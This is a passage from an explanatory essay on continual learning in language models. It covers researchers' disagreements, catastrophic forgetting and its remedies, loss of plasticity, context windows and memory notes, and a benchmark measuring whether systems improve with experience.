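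They also disagree about designs. In Sutton's architecture every component keeps learning, whereas System M stays fixed throughout the agent's life. Sutton considers human text a poor foundation, while Karpathy is willing to build on it. These researchers share Patel's dissatisfaction with current models, but they don't agree on what needs solving, so it would be a mistake to count them all as supporting his premise 4, that learning on the job will take years.

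These gaps may still have a common cause. Sutton told Patel that catastrophic forgetting is a case of bad generalization, because training on one thing changes a model's behaviour on others in the wrong way. He thinks that nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, favours solutions that generalize well, and that when models do generalize, it is because researchers tinkered until they did. If he is right, one discovery could bring both better generalization and safe weight updates. If the problems are separate, AGI might have to wait until researchers have solved each of them. Nobody in this debate has conclusive evidence either way.

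### Amodei and Douglas expect less trouble

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells models built with the methods that Sutton rejects. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was not as difficult as it seems, but the remark included nothing that outsiders could check. He explained his thinking at length in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

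He accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with structure shaped by evolution. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If that is right, a model's training data is only partly comparable with a child's. Sutskever's point about algebra and code is the natural reply, and it goes unanswered in the interview.

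Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize better as its tasks become more varied, and he bases this on the history of language models. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. Models could then continue patterns they had never seen, such as house prices listed beside floor areas. He says Anthropic builds training tasks to get this broader effect, not to cover every skill. The precedent is encouraging, but it concerns a different kind of training. Also, when Sutskever said that models generalized badly, he was looking at ones that had already had plenty of reinforcement learning.

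Amodei's second argument is that models can do much of this learning within the context window. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and models learn from what they read there. He points to programming, where he rarely hears complaints that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. Claude reads the code and picks up in one session what might take a new engineer six months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thinks this proves his point, because the model got everything it needed from the context window.

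Amodei is relying on written records. When Patel brought up his video editors, Amodei said that a future model would look through past interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions online, and would ask Patel and his staff questions. That might work well, but an edit history shows which cuts an editor made and often not why, and Patel says his editors take months to absorb those reasons. Success in programming is good evidence about jobs that leave a similarly full record, but weaker evidence about other jobs.

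Amodei thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he acknowledges there may be gaps. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he sees a good chance of success within a year or two. His forecast could therefore hold if either approach works.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more dismissive of the problem. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts clever people from more useful work. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

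Sholto Douglas, Amodei's colleague, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, and his prediction is the easiest to check against a date. As of early October 2026, most deployed models still run on fixed weights, so on a strict reading the prediction has less than three months left to come true. If good notes and long contexts count as a solution, he could claim to be right already.

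## Why does training on new data erase old knowledge?

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on one task alone changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, whatever this does to the others. A model with only two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting comes about. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as its input, and its output is

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Both weights start at 1. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, which the model already outputs, since 1 + 1 = 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3, but the model outputs 1.

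Now suppose the model trains on task B alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second input is 0 in task B, so w₂ stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 3. The model now correctly outputs 3 on task B, but it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on task A.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of (3, −1) give 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on task B didn't find these weights because the error on task B doesn't depend on w₂, so w₂ never changed. The model forgot task A because it was trained on one task after the other.

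### Going back over old examples

The most direct remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training. Suppose the model trains on B and A in turn, and corrects its error completely each time. In task A both inputs are 1, so the two weights share the correction equally.

| Latest training | Weights | Task A (target 2) | Task B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
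| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| A | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (3, −1).

However, replay requires keeping old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples has to grow with each task. The share of old examples in the training data also matters. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical setting in which old and new behaviour share a fixed total probability. In that setting, if 10% of the examples in supervised training are old, the best-fitting model produces the old behaviour 10% of the time.

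The human brain may use a kind of replay. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a theory that people have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly. The cortex then learns from it gradually, mixed in with other experiences, so the new memory doesn't overwrite older knowledge. A language model with a file of notes has something like the first system, but most products have nothing like the second, which would move the notes into the weights.

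### Protecting old weights or adding new ones

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to avoid storing old examples. They took their idea from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months, and if researchers erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill. The team's method, elastic weight consolidation, makes important weights harder to change. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

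L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

- L(θ) is the total that training tries to make small, and θ stands for all the weights.
- L_B(θ) is the error on task B alone.
- Σᵢ means a sum over every weight, where i is the number of the weight.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.
- Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to task A. It comes from a table called the Fisher information matrix. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) computes it by measuring how strongly the probability of the correct answers responds to a small change in the weight, squaring the result and averaging over a sample of task A's examples.
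- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on task A.

The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty with equal stiffness on every weight reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The method also let a single network learn several Atari games in sequence, although that system also used short-term replay and reserved a few weights for each game.

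The method fails on the two-weight model. Both weights matter equally to task A, so F is 1 for each. If L_B is half the squared error and λ is 1, training stops at (2, 1), where task A gives 3 instead of 2 and task B gives 2 instead of 3. Changing λ shifts error from one task to the other, but w₂ stays at 1. The formula has one importance score per weight, so it cannot represent that a fall in w₂ would offset a rise in w₁. The full Fisher matrix contains this information, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks have so many weights that a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one.

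A third remedy is to add capacity. The two-weight model could keep both weights at 1 and add 2 to its output on task B. Both answers would be correct, but the system would need to know which task it was doing, and it would grow with every task. Low-rank adaptation also adds weights, but it doesn't prevent forgetting if those weights are active on every task. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with this method in language models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

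The same paper also tested a simple remedy that combines a form of replay with a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. With a light penalty, the models learned the new material as well as they did under standard fine-tuning and, on average, forgot less than a seventh as much. With a penalty ten times as strong, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less.

Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. If a network changes easily, it loses old knowledge, and if it resists change, it learns slowly. The best balance also varies from one piece of knowledge to another, so no single setting of λ suits them all. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot that pushes boxes with different weight distributions. If its early training covered some kinds of box poorly, it should revise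 what it learned about those and leave the rest alone, so some forgetting is desirable. Likewise, when a supplier stops sending pro forma invoices, the accounts department's model should drop its rule for that supplier and keep the others.

### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures and was then tested on 200 new ones. On early tasks it got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a much simpler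 model. The tasks had not become harder, and forgetting cannot explain the decline because the network was never retested on old tasks.

A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning had the same trouble, even when its surroundings didn't change. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. Many units in its networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input, and others had become too similar to one another.

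Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how each weight should change. It starts from random weights, and Dohare and colleagues argue that training gradually uses up this initial variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. After each update, it recalculates a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and Σ|w| is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. The algorithm then exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates, since it would otherwise be the next one replaced. Replacements are rare.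 In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

Continual backpropagation did best on the ImageNet tasks and showed no sign of decline. A simple penalty on large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. The team did not test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

Two years later, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran such a study on small language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each before switching to the next. After each cycle, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. Training on the other languages helped at first, but eventually every model began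 to learn Vietnamese more slowly. This happened after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

The onset followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts, and P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. By this formula, the decline would start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, but both figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested. They fit earlier work by other researchers, who found that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion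 tokens of pretraining and saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-weight models at 2 trillion.

The two million words a clerk encounters in six months are about a millionth of 1.8 trillion tokens, so one firm's corrections would hardly reduce a model's ability to learn. But pretraining counts towards the total, and a small model with very long pretraining may be close to the limit before the firm starts correcting it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested continual backpropagation as a remedy but did not test it. Sutton's co-founder Javed told Sequoia Capital that their methods would not work if added to an existing model, and that developers would have to use them to train a new one from scratch.

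### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it produces itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this difference greatly affects forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them.

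They could predict the amount of forgetting from a measure of how far the model had moved from its original behaviour on the new task:

average over x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

In this formula, x is a prompt from the new task and y is a possible answer. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and π(y|x) is the same probability after training. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave. A curve based on this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

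The small network's task shows why the two methods differ. The network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. If it already tends to answer "4" when shown a 4, reinforcement learning rewards that answer and the network doesn't need to change. A supervised example might give the label as "0", which is also correct but further from what the network already does. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that stayed as close as possible to the original behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from the answers the model trains on, and a developer could get it without rewards.

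Some later findings are consistent with this. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved further from their original versions, though less so in larger models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of reasoning models lost almost none of its ability to follow instructions during further reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a very simple model theoretically and shows that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style.

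Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, disagree that reinforcement learning solves the problem. They suspected that earlier tests used tasks too familiar to the models, so they chose five recent ones, including medical images, navigation and financial charts, and trained a model with 4 billion weights on them in sequence. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop with reinforcement learning was about half as large, which supports the original comparison, but losing 11 points over five tasks would be serious for a model that had to learn a new task every week.

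Luo and colleagues also argue that forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks, and that change on the new task is a good guide only if the old and new tasks are similar. The two-weight model supports this. Weights of (3, 1) and (3, −1) both give 3 on task B, so a measure taken on task B cannot distinguish them, yet only one has forgotten task A. Shenfeld and colleagues' measure is therefore useful but not always reliable, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it on the largest models. Luo and colleagues' remedy, which resembles elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With it, the average fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

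### Was forgetting the wrong problem?

Lampinen thinks research on continual learning focused for too long on preventing forgetting in small networks. Larger models forget less, especially after pretraining. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, and he argues that this could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Even when a network's performance on an old task collapses, much of the knowledge often survives in its earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can restore performance.

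The success of staged training is good evidence that developers can manage forgetting when they plan each stage and check the result, but weaker evidence that they can manage it in a model that updates itself every night from the corrections of one firm's supervisor. Severe forgetting still occurs in models with 14 billion weights when nobody takes precautions. The experiments also justify more concern about loss of plasticity than Lampinen shows. He says that layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, can substantially reduce this loss, but the language models that lost plasticity in 2026 used both.

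He thinks the real problem is that models don't build enough on what they have learned. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better. Likewise, learning the first supplier's invoice should make the second supplier's easier for the clerk to deal with. Replay and penalties can lead the two-weight model to (3, −1), or part of the way there, but they would not help it learn a third task faster.

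Lampinen sees no general method for carrying what a model learns in its context into later work. He thinks combining existing methods may be enough, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains on them. The main obstacles would then be the cost and difficulty of updating models often, or separately for each user. Otherwise, developers will have to remove the sharp division between learning in the context window and learning in the weights, perhaps with new designs whose parts update at different speeds. Connections in the brain have no such division and change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime. He adds that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a field of mathematics less efficiently than a person can still discover something new in it.

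## Can a long context window and written notes replace learning?

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently in its sixth month than in its first if its context window contains different text. The supervisor's explanation of pro forma invoices changed the model's behavior this way in week one. Long context windows and written notes are meant to produce the same effect over months of work.

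### How text changes what a fixed model does

Most language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query, q, with the key kⱼ of each token j up to that point, and takes an average of the values vⱼ in which close matches count for more:

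output = Σⱼ aⱼ·vⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here q·kⱼ measures how well the query matches the key, d is the number of entries in each key, and the shares aⱼ add up to 1. Training fixes how the model computes queries, keys and values, but the results depend on the text. When the model reaches a new invoice headed "pro forma", some of its queries can match keys from the supervisor's explanation, and the explanation then affects its decision.

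Software around the model controls which text it sees. When the window is nearly full, compaction replaces older text with a summary. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party guide, the summaries in Claude Code keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drop redundant tool output. The model then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Because the summary is written before it is clear which details will matter later, it may omit one that is needed, which can lead to mistakes like the undone optimisation that annoyed Patel.

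Notes last from one session to the next. A skill file is a note with instructions for one kind of task, such as processing supplier invoices. The model opens it only when such a task comes up. With retrieval, a search program compares the current request with a store of documents and copies the best matches into the context window, so the store can be much larger than the window.

### Memory in Claude and ChatGPT

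Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of documentation for software developers, describes a folder of files that Claude can read, edit and delete across sessions. The developer's own software stores the files. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic instructs Claude to check the folder first and to assume that its context window could be emptied at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading these files and ends by updating the log. Claude should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, because later sessions will rely on the log.

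Claude's consumer app also has a memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat, whereas an older version summarised the user's chats once a day. On paid plans, Claude can also use retrieval to search past chats. Each project has its own separate memory.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system continually updates. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It does not keep every detail, and it looks for old context only when this is likely to improve a response. OpenAI also wants memories to stay current, since a note about a party planned for next Saturday will be out of date by Sunday. OpenAI's own scores for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's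 *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

Users of both products can read and correct much of what the system has stored, which they could not do with a change to the weights. But most of the examples in these documents are facts and preferences, such as a user's role, current projects and preferred coding style. A video editor's judgement is harder to store this way. OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts by default, so the accounts department's lessons would stay in its notes and not reach the next model's weights.

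### Six months in the window

The firm could try to avoid the risks of summarising by keeping the clerk's whole six months, about 1,000 hours of work, in the context window. At an assumed 10,000 tokens an hour, that is 10 million tokens. This rate is several times the language a person hears and reads in an hour, which leaves room for spreadsheets, invoices and the model's own reasoning.

To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each layer has 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes. The cache for one token is then

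2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. The cache for one worker's ten million tokens takes up about 3.3 TB. If a chip has 200 GB of memory, the cache needs 17 chips, not counting the model's weights. A disk can hold it cheaply while the model is idle. But with ordinary attention, the model has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so a 300-token email would mean reading about 1,000 TB.

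Computation also grows faster than the context length, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A context of 10 million tokens needs about 100 times as many comparisons as one of 1 million.

Patel acknowledges that changes to the transformer have greatly lengthened the context it can handle. The hypothetical model in this example already saves memory by using eight key-value heads; with 64, it would need 26 TB. The table shows how further changes would affect the same model.

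| Change to the design | Cache for six months |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 TB |
| Store each number in 1 byte | 1.6 TB |
| Let three layers in four see only recent text | about 0.8 TB |
| Both of these | about 0.4 TB |
| Both, and merge every ten stored tokens into one | about 0.04 TB |

The last version would fit on a single chip, but each change can reduce accuracy. Rounding makes the numbers less precise, most layers can no longer access week one directly, and merging tokens blurs details that the firm wanted to keep. Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites research on compressing caches by merging tokens, and reports that a model can sometimes combine compressed caches to use knowledge from several document collections.

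Even with a complete cache, the model may overlook what it needs. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, cites tests that hide one fact in a long text. Recall got worse as the text got longer, an effect called "context rot". Amodei told Patel that one possible reason is that a company may train a model on short contexts and then let customers use it with long ones. Training on longer contexts might help, but it costs more.

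In its own 2025 test of multi-step searches, Anthropic improved its agents' performance by 29% just by clearing old material from the context window. Some of the gain may have come from agents no longer running out of room. A comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes another approach, recursive language models. The long text stays outside the window, and the model writes code to search it and calls copies of itself to read the pieces. With GPT-5, this took several times as long as reading the text normally but gave better results, even on texts short enough to fit in the window.

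### How long would notes last?

Notes need much less room than the full record. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a window of a million tokens, half of which it needs for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, its notes will fill the other half in 50 days. The full record of the clerk's work, at 80,000 tokens a day, would fill the same space in just over six days. More detailed documentation stays on disk, where the model can look it up when necessary.

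The essay predicts that the developer will have released a better model by the time the space runs out. The new model would inherit the notes and could shorten them, because a model that knows more needs less explanation. If it needed only 1,000 tokens of new notes a day, the space would last 500 days.

The essay's numbers are invented, but they show that space need not be the main problem. The model also has to write useful notes, which requires distinguishing what it learned during the session from what a fresh copy would already know, and predicting how that copy will interpret the notes.

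The essay suggests using reinforcement learning to train this skill. After finishing a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on further tasks. The reward would depend on how well both the model and the copy did, with a penalty for long notes. Most of the further tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model would also learn when to ignore a note. This is a sensible way to address Kimi K2.5's overuse of its notes, but the essay doesn't test it.

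### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in March 2026 that longer contexts and better notes would not give a model what he considers real continual learning. His examples of real learners include AlphaZero and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Both choose actions and permanently change themselves so that later actions are better. They can build new ideas on earlier ones and discover things nobody has shown them.

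Byrnes asks readers to imagine a program called a deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random play and improves over a million steps as a learning rule updates its weights. Meanwhile, developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving to the point of playing far better than anything it had seen, even if its context window could hold the next 10 million moves.

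The transformer has learned to copy the program's outputs, but the program improved because its weights kept changing. To continue that improvement with its own weights frozen, the transformer would have to simulate another network and millions of successive changes to it. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and find the original learning algorithm, but training a transformer only finds the closest match among the computations a transformer can perform. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find the result of millions of learning steps is to run them, which is actual learning rather than imitation.

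Pretraining on human text is also a form of imitation. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But he doubts that it can imitate how that person would change over years of building a new field.

He describes this as a narrow point and does not conclude that language models are stupid or cannot lead to superintelligence. He accepts that learning in context can mimic a few steps of weight updating, so future models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute. His argument also leaves open whether a system could learn continually by running code that gathers data and retrains the model in a loop, because the learning would then come from real weight updates.

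In discussion with critics, Byrnes gave another reason why textbooks in the context window might not be enough. Suppose a developer removed everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on it in the window. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. The model has a fixed number of layers to work through this chain and must start again for every token it writes, whereas a student can return the next day with the first few ideas already learned. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at problems that went beyond the textbooks, but nobody has run the experiment.

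### Replies to Byrnes

One critic answered that a model can write down its conclusions and read them back, which lets it reason through many more steps than it has layers. The critic added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that its early layers can absorb quickly, because this training rewards whatever works and doesn't require the model to copy anyone. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is another page of the textbook, which the model must understand from scratch each time. The critic granted that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. The disagreement remains open because neither worked out how many layers a given chain of concepts would need.

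Other critics pointed to meta-training, in which a model is trained on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Some researchers have trained transformers on the complete histories of other agents learning by trial and error, and report that the transformers then improve within the context window while their weights stay fixed. Byrnes suspects that these transformers copy good strategies from the later parts of the histories and don't learn how to discover them. He suggests cutting the histories off before the original agent reaches its best performance, to see whether the transformer continues to improve. A critic who had cited one paper as a counterexample conceded that its graph did not show such continued improvement.

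Another critic trained a small network to imitate an algorithm for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 rounds, but the network kept learning until round 100. This suggests that frozen weights do not rule out learning in principle. But the problem mostly requires keeping a tally for each machine, which is very different from inventing linear algebra.

The most practical reply is to accept that learning in the context window is not enough and to add periodic fine-tuning, much as Lampinen suggests. This moves the results into the weights, so that each round starts from a higher level. One critic who had long argued that learning in context would not suffice said that this view had made his predictions worse. He now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning, will be enough. Byrnes's argument about imitation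 is compatible with this, although he separately doubts that language models left to themselves could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. If the critic is right, the limits of imitation are a weak reason to expect a long delay.

Byrnes's argument is also weaker for ordinary jobs than for new sciences. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. Likewise, a model's training data already includes pro forma invoices, so it only has to be given the names of the suppliers that send them. But AGI would also have to do a lot of research, some of which produces new concepts.

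### Does experience have to go into the weights?

Patel objects to long contexts partly because they would be expensive, since the cache would keep growing as the model learned from more users. He also thinks storing everything is the wrong way to learn. People compress their experience, and he argues that this helps them generalise. A few people can recall random tables of numbers years later, which is roughly how models retain what is in their context windows, but most human learning does not work like that.

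A calculation shows how compression can help. Suppose the firm has 1,000 old bills and wants to record which ones it should have paid. A list with one yes-or-no answer per bill takes 1,000 bits. A 100-bit rule might give the right answer for all but 20. It takes about 10 bits to identify each exception, so the rule and its exceptions take about 300 bits. The rule also gives an answer for the next bill, which is not on the list.

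But a written note can contain that rule, so compression alone does not require changing the weights. Patel's argument holds only if some useful patterns can be stored in weights but not written down. This is more plausible for playing the saxophone than for handling invoices. A change to the weights can also affect everything the model does, without the model having to retrieve the right note.

Byrnes compares a model reading about a new field to an engineer who wakes up in 2100 with a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks in sciences that do not exist today. The engineer would have to study for years before being able to use the database. The analogy fits a model that lacks the basic concepts, but pretraining has already given models the concepts behind most office work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that people need to change their brains partly because they can hold only about ten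 things in mind at once. A model with a million tokens in its context window has less need to change its weights.

Keeping lessons outside the weights also has practical advantages. A firm with its own specially trained model might have to retrain it whenever the developer released a better one, whereas a firm that kept notes could give them to the new model. The firm with its own model might also lose the savings from processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. But Lampinen points out that neither notes nor training can expand without limit, because a model cannot fit every note into its context window or train on every past context.

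A direct test would give two copies of a model the same six months of work experience, one through notes and the other through training. Both would then deal with a supplier new to them and do a task, such as video editing, where the lessons are hard to put into words. If Patel is right about compression, the trained copy should do better, especially at video editing.

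## Do current systems improve with experience when tested?

Suppose two models each process 100 invoices in January and 100 more in June. The first gets 90 right both times, while the second gets 50 right in January and 70 in June. Most benchmarks pose separate questions and average the results, so they would rank the first model higher and miss the improvement in the second. As Asawa argues in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a model can score well without learning anything from experience.

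Testing the same model twice doesn't show whether it improved with experience, because the June invoices might have been easier than the earlier ones. A fair test would also give the model the June invoices with its memory wiped and compare its two June results.

### The gain measure

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made this comparison on six kinds of work: fixing bugs, querying a database, finding free radio channels, forecasting patients' survival, predicting furniture sales and playing poker. In each, the problems share some hidden regularity, such as an opponent's fixed betting habits, that a model can discover along the way but could not know from its training. A system works through the problems in order and keeps its history. It also attempts each problem from a fresh start. Its gain is

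gain = (R_history − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

R_history is the system's average reward with its history, R_fresh is its average reward without it, and R_max is the highest average reward possible. The denominator is how much the system could have improved. A system that goes from 80 to 90 out of 100 has a gain of 50%, as does one that goes from 20 to 60. A negative gain means experience made the system worse.

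The researchers also report a normalized reward, which replaces R_fresh with GPT-5.4's fresh-start result. This measures every system against the same baseline, so it compares how well they performed rather than how much they improved.

### Forty questions about a strange database

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, such as how many verified purchases the electronics section contains. Nobody tells it how the database is organised. The researchers shortened the column names, using "prc" for price and "vrf" for verified purchases. They stored electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and added decoy columns, including an out-of-date average rating.

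The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so an agent that uses three scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where the verified purchases are can answer a later question about them with one query, whereas a copy without that memory would need two or three more to find them.

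After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated prices for electronics but leave the old column in place, and they split the dates of musical instrument reviews into separate year and month columns. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier may read an outdated price and confidently give a wrong answer.

Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, did best on this task. Its average reward was 0.205 from a fresh start and 0.551 with its history, so its gain was

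(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.44, or 44%

The maximum of 1 is unrealistic, however, because an agent would have to answer every question correctly without querying the database. An agent that answered every question correctly with one query each would earn 0.933. With that as the maximum, Claude Code's gain would have been about 48%. Bug fixing and sales prediction also have maximums that no system could reach in practice, so gains on these tasks somewhat understate how much of the possible improvement a system made.

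### Full histories and managed memories

The next table gives averages over all six tasks for some of the 12 systems. "Full history" means the system keeps the whole record in its context window for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

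| System | Gain | Normalized reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
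| GPT-5.4 with ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 with a notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

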